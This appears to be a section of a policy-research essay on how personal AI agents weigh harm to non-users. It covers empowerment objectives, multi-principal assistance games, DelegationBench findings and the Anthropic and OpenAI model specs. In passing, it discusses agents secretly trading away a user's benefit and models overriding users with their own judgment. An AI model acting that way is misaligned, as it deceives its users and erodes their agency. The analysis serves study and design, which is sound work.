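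Both formulas compare an action with doing nothing, so they don't penalize a failure to help. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the assistant left a bystander trapped behind a box, and neither formula would have discouraged this. That may seem right to someone who thinks an agent's only duty to outsiders is not to harm them.

Yang and colleagues also point out that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence even when every state remains reachable, because someone else may control which state occurs. Side-effect penalties are therefore better suited to preventing deleted files and broken equipment than to handling conflicts between people.

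### Preserving other people's choices

A developer can instead measure what other people are still able to do. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the number of choices open to another agent, without needing to work out what that agent wanted. For a personal agent, the developer could turn this measure into a limit, such as requiring that Ben can still meet on at least three of the four days he could before.

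Yang and colleagues tested a version based on empowerment, their measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. The assistant maximised

J(user) + J(bystander)

where J is a person's empowerment added up over an episode. This is a weighted sum with λ = 1, applied to influence instead of welfare.

One experiment used 110 generated grid layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106 layouts, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. Compared with the user-only assistant, the joint objective significantly lowered the user's reward, earned by reaching goals, and significantly raised the bystander's.

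The experiment shows that the objective can protect a bystander but may reduce the user's reward. The paper doesn't report the average size of either change, so it is unclear whether the bystander gained more than the user lost. In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

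The method requires the agent to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows. Preserving a bystander's influence can also be the wrong aim. For example, a woman who leaves her husband reduces his influence over her day, and an agent that tried to preserve it would work against her.

### Serving several principals

In an assistance game, a mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person knows what they want and an assistant does not. Both receive the person's reward, so the assistant has a reason to learn the person's goals by watching and asking. A multi-principal version has several people with different goals. The assistant might then choose the action that maximises

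Σ w_i × E[U_i(a) | what person i has said and done]

where w_i is person i's weight and E is the assistant's best estimate of how much action a would benefit that person.

People may exaggerate to influence this estimate. Suppose one free room is worth 30 minutes to Ana and 20 to Ben. If Ben says it is worth 40, the assistant gives it to him and the office loses 10 minutes. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are at least three options and any of them can win, every voting rule either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Giving each person a fixed monthly budget of booking points would help, because exaggerating would use up points they might need later.

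This model fits a family or team that shares an assistant, but Ben is not a principal of Ana's agent. Chen and colleagues reserve that term for users on whose behalf the assistant is meant to act, for example by pursuing their goals or following their instructions. If Ana's agent treated Ben as a principal, he might be able to give it orders, which is much more than having it consider his interests. Even a shared assistant may not distinguish between its principals, because the standard conversation format has a single "user" role for all human input.

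### What developers can do with language models

The formulas are useful mainly in training and in judging the results. A language model doesn't calculate λ before it answers a question about a sister, so the agent needs simpler habits in a conversation.

An agent can ask for the other person's view. When a user complains about a sister, the agent can ask how she would describe the quarrel. When a user wants to hold a room, it may be able to ask the coworker. Suppose Ben's losses in the earlier table are averages. Half the time he has no meetings and loses nothing, and half the time he loses twice the amount shown. At λ = 0.6, an agent that doesn't know which is true should hold one room, for a score of 28. If it learns that Ben has no meetings, it can hold three rooms and score 54. If it learns that he does, it should wait and score 25. Asking therefore gives an average score of 39.5, which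 is 11.5 higher than not asking, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than 11.5 minutes of Ana's time. An agent with λ = 0 would have no reason to ask, because it would hold three rooms whatever Ben replied.

An agent can also tell its user about the harm to others and let the user decide. Ana's agent might say that holding three rooms will probably leave Ben without one on Monday, and that holding only one would save her 20 fewer minutes. If 40% of users then chose one room, the average loss to someone in Ben's position would fall from 50 minutes to 34. Users would start to ignore such warnings if they appeared all day, so a developer should reserve them for large or irreversible harms.

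Asking the user before acting mainly protects the user. If Ana approves the booking, Ben still loses his room. Current models also don't ask reliably. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. On a subset of 48, the models also had to carry out the task with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

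Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models acted by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models. This is weak evidence about how models treat non-users, because people can see a result without being harmed by it and the pairs for each feature came from only three kinds of situation. The human standard was also uncertain, since the three computer science students who labelled the 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79.

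When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, the models followed them with balanced accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. A developer may therefore get better results from an instruction such as "never hold more than one room without asking" than from a general instruction to be considerate. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent only for certain high-stakes actions or sensitive fields, since asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

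Training offers a more direct way to apply a weight. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and users tend to rate flattering advice higher. A developer could add ratings from the people affected:

reward = user's rating + λ × affected person's rating

Suppose a flattering reply gets 8 out of 10 from the user and 3 from the user's sister, while a more candid reply gets 7 and 6. If λ is the weight on the sister's rating, the candid reply earns more when 7 + 6λ is greater than 8 + 3λ, which requires λ to be above 1/3. The developer should record the two ratings separately, because a combined score would hide who objected. The developer also can't assume that every objection is justified. An abusive husband would give a low rating to advice that helped his wife leave, so independent readers who know the facts would be better judges in such cases.

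Finally, a developer can base its decision to release an agent on measured spillovers. The release rule needs a limit on harm to non-users and a separate check of the full-rollout effect, because an agent can pass a test based only on the third-party weight λ and still harm everyone at full rollout. In the crowded office at 50% saturation, users gain 0.5 hours each and the same number of non-users lose 1.5. The weighted sum is proportional to 0.5 − 1.5λ, so a company with λ = 0.2 would release the agent. Full rollout would then leave every worker an hour worse off, including the users the company meant to favour.

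### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Two leading developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Both documents combine firm limits with instructions to use judgement, and neither contains a number like λ.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, though the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of them. The January 2026 version lists not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf as one standard of good professional conduct. It says Claude should extend decency and care to people who are not its principals, but treat their instructions as information, not commands. When judging possible harm, Claude should consider how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and whether they consented.

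Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for harm it causes directly than for harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. A personal agent that cancels Ben's booking harms him directly. If it advises Ana to confront him, the harm depends on her decision, so the stricter standard would not apply, even though agents may affect relationships more often through advice than through direct action.

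In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing "serious harm to users or others" among its goals, and told models to follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer response. The October 2026 revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the guidance around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

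Two of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec cover non-users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI also added a default about following relevant social norms.

The revision warns against overriding the user. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that a model which privately decides what someone really wants, or what society should choose, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help the user reflect, but should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision. The passage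 accounts for the email's recipient only indirectly, through the user's possible regret. If the user would never regret sending it, any protection for the recipient has to come from the parts of the document about harm and care.

The principle "Control and communicate side effects" has also moved from the root level, where users, developers and OpenAI's own system messages could not override it, to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. In general, a protection that users can switch off is weakest for non-users when the user doesn't care about them. Root-level rules don't have this weakness, and the revised description of that level puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and breaking the law. Under a new note, models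 also must not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which matters for agents that can hand work to other agents.

In the terms used above, both companies maximise something close to the user's benefit, subject to caps on serious harm, and give an unstated weight to milder harms such as crowded rooms and hurt feelings. Supporters of loyalty could accept most of this approach, but would object mainly to the discretion it leaves the developer.

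### Who sets the weight

If Ana sets λ herself, using it doesn't conflict with her agent's loyalty to her. The agent is carrying out her wish to be considerate, just as it would carry out her wish to spend less. But the users who impose most on others may choose the lowest weights.

An employer has a good claim to set how much weight an agent gives non-users in decisions about office rooms, since it owns the rooms and answers to everybody who uses them, but that claim doesn't extend to what an agent tells Ana about her sister. Legislators can set limits for everyone, but they can't foresee every small conflict, so the developer decides many cases by default. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs.

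The developer also has to choose units. A λ of 1 treats the two people equally only if their outcomes are on the same scale, such as minutes. If the developer measures Ana's benefit in minutes and Ben's distress on a ten-point scale, λ = 1 makes a point of distress equivalent to one minute, which almost nobody would defend.

Supporters of loyalty would again argue for fixed limits, because a user can check whether an agent held more than one room but not whether it actually applied a weight of 0.6. This argument is strong when a developer acts alone, but much weaker when an employer sets a public weight for its own rooms and measures the results.

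### Estimating what non-users want

An agent that has never spoken to a particular non-user has to guess what that person would lose, and reading their messages to find out would invade their privacy. It is safer to assume that they have the interests most people share, such as not having their time wasted, their private information exposed or their work damaged. A developer can protect these interests with a few rules.

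Supporters of the loyalty view accept rules of this kind more readily than guesses about individuals. They would add that even a polite question to Ben can reveal Ana's plans, and that Ben may exaggerate once he knows his answer affects what her agent does. Both points are fair, especially when people are bargaining against each other. They matter less between coworkers who share a calendar, because they have less to hide and have to keep working together.

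### Many non-users against one user

In a weighted sum, small harms to enough third parties can outweigh any benefit to the user. Suppose that leaving an unhappy marriage is worth 10 to a woman, and 60 relatives and neighbours would each be upset by 1. If third parties have a weight of λ = 0.2, their distress counts for 12, so the agent would advise her to stay.

Averaging the non-users' outcomes instead of adding them up would stop this. Her decision would then score 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, no matter how many neighbours disapproved. But averaging also makes taking a minute from 10,000 people no worse than taking a minute from one.

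A better solution is to count only some preferences. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about what other people have or do, which he called external preferences. The neighbours' disapproval is external, so an agent could ignore it. Ben's need for a room concerns his own work, so it would still count. The distinction is not always clear, since the woman's marriage also affects her children's own lives.

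Defenders of loyalty take the example to show that an adviser should not add up people's interests at all, because the woman came for help and the number of neighbours affected should not change what she gets. Most people would probably agree about the marriage. The argument is less persuasive about the rooms, where ignoring many small losses left everyone worse off. Developers and employers can deal with those losses by measuring totals and setting limits, without asking an agent to add up interests during a conversation.

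### Whether agents should disclose their weighting

The two sides mostly agree on disclosure. An agent that secretly gives up some of its user's benefit breaches loyalty even if the cause is good, so supporters of loyalty have strong reason to demand disclosure. Disclosure would also help non-users, since Ben could find out what Ana's agent may do to him.

Most people would learn very little from a published λ. A rule such as "This agent will not hold more than one room" is easier to understand and test. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that disclosure works only when consumers have real alternatives and the time, attention and skill to evaluate what is disclosed.

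Developers should also base the weight they disclose on the agent's actions. Evaluators can estimate a weight by offering an agent the same choice at different prices. An agent that holds one room in the earlier example acts as if its λ were between 0.5 and 0.75. Asking the model how it would treat Ben is less reliable, because Pochampally found a gap between models' judgments and their actions. The weight may also vary between situations, and a single published figure would then mislead people.

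### Whether users would switch to a more partial agent

Agents that consider non-users may lose customers. Ana gets 40 minutes a week from an agent that holds one room and could get 60 from a rival that holds three. OpenAI makes a related prediction that developers who build on its models and impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market".

Suppose 100 users have agents that hold one room each, and coworkers lose 20 minutes per user. If 25 of them switch to the rival, which makes coworkers lose 60 minutes per user, those 25 cause half of the 3,000 minutes lost. The loss could be larger if the users who switch also book the most meetings.

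Some users would stay. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the people who tried three unlabelled versions of an adviser did not want to keep the flattering one. People may also prefer an agent that keeps them on good terms with their coworkers, but nobody has tested how many would give up 20 minutes a week for that.

A defender of loyalty would say that a limit adopted by only one developer mostly disadvantages that developer's own users, and that a limit should apply to every agent or to none. This is easy to arrange for room bookings, because the booking system can reject a second reservation whichever company's agent makes it, so Ana gains nothing by switching agents. No such system exists for advice about a user's sister. A developer can still have its agent consider the sister's interests and show users that this helps them keep the relationship, but where the two people's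 interests really conflict, some users will choose an agent that takes their side.
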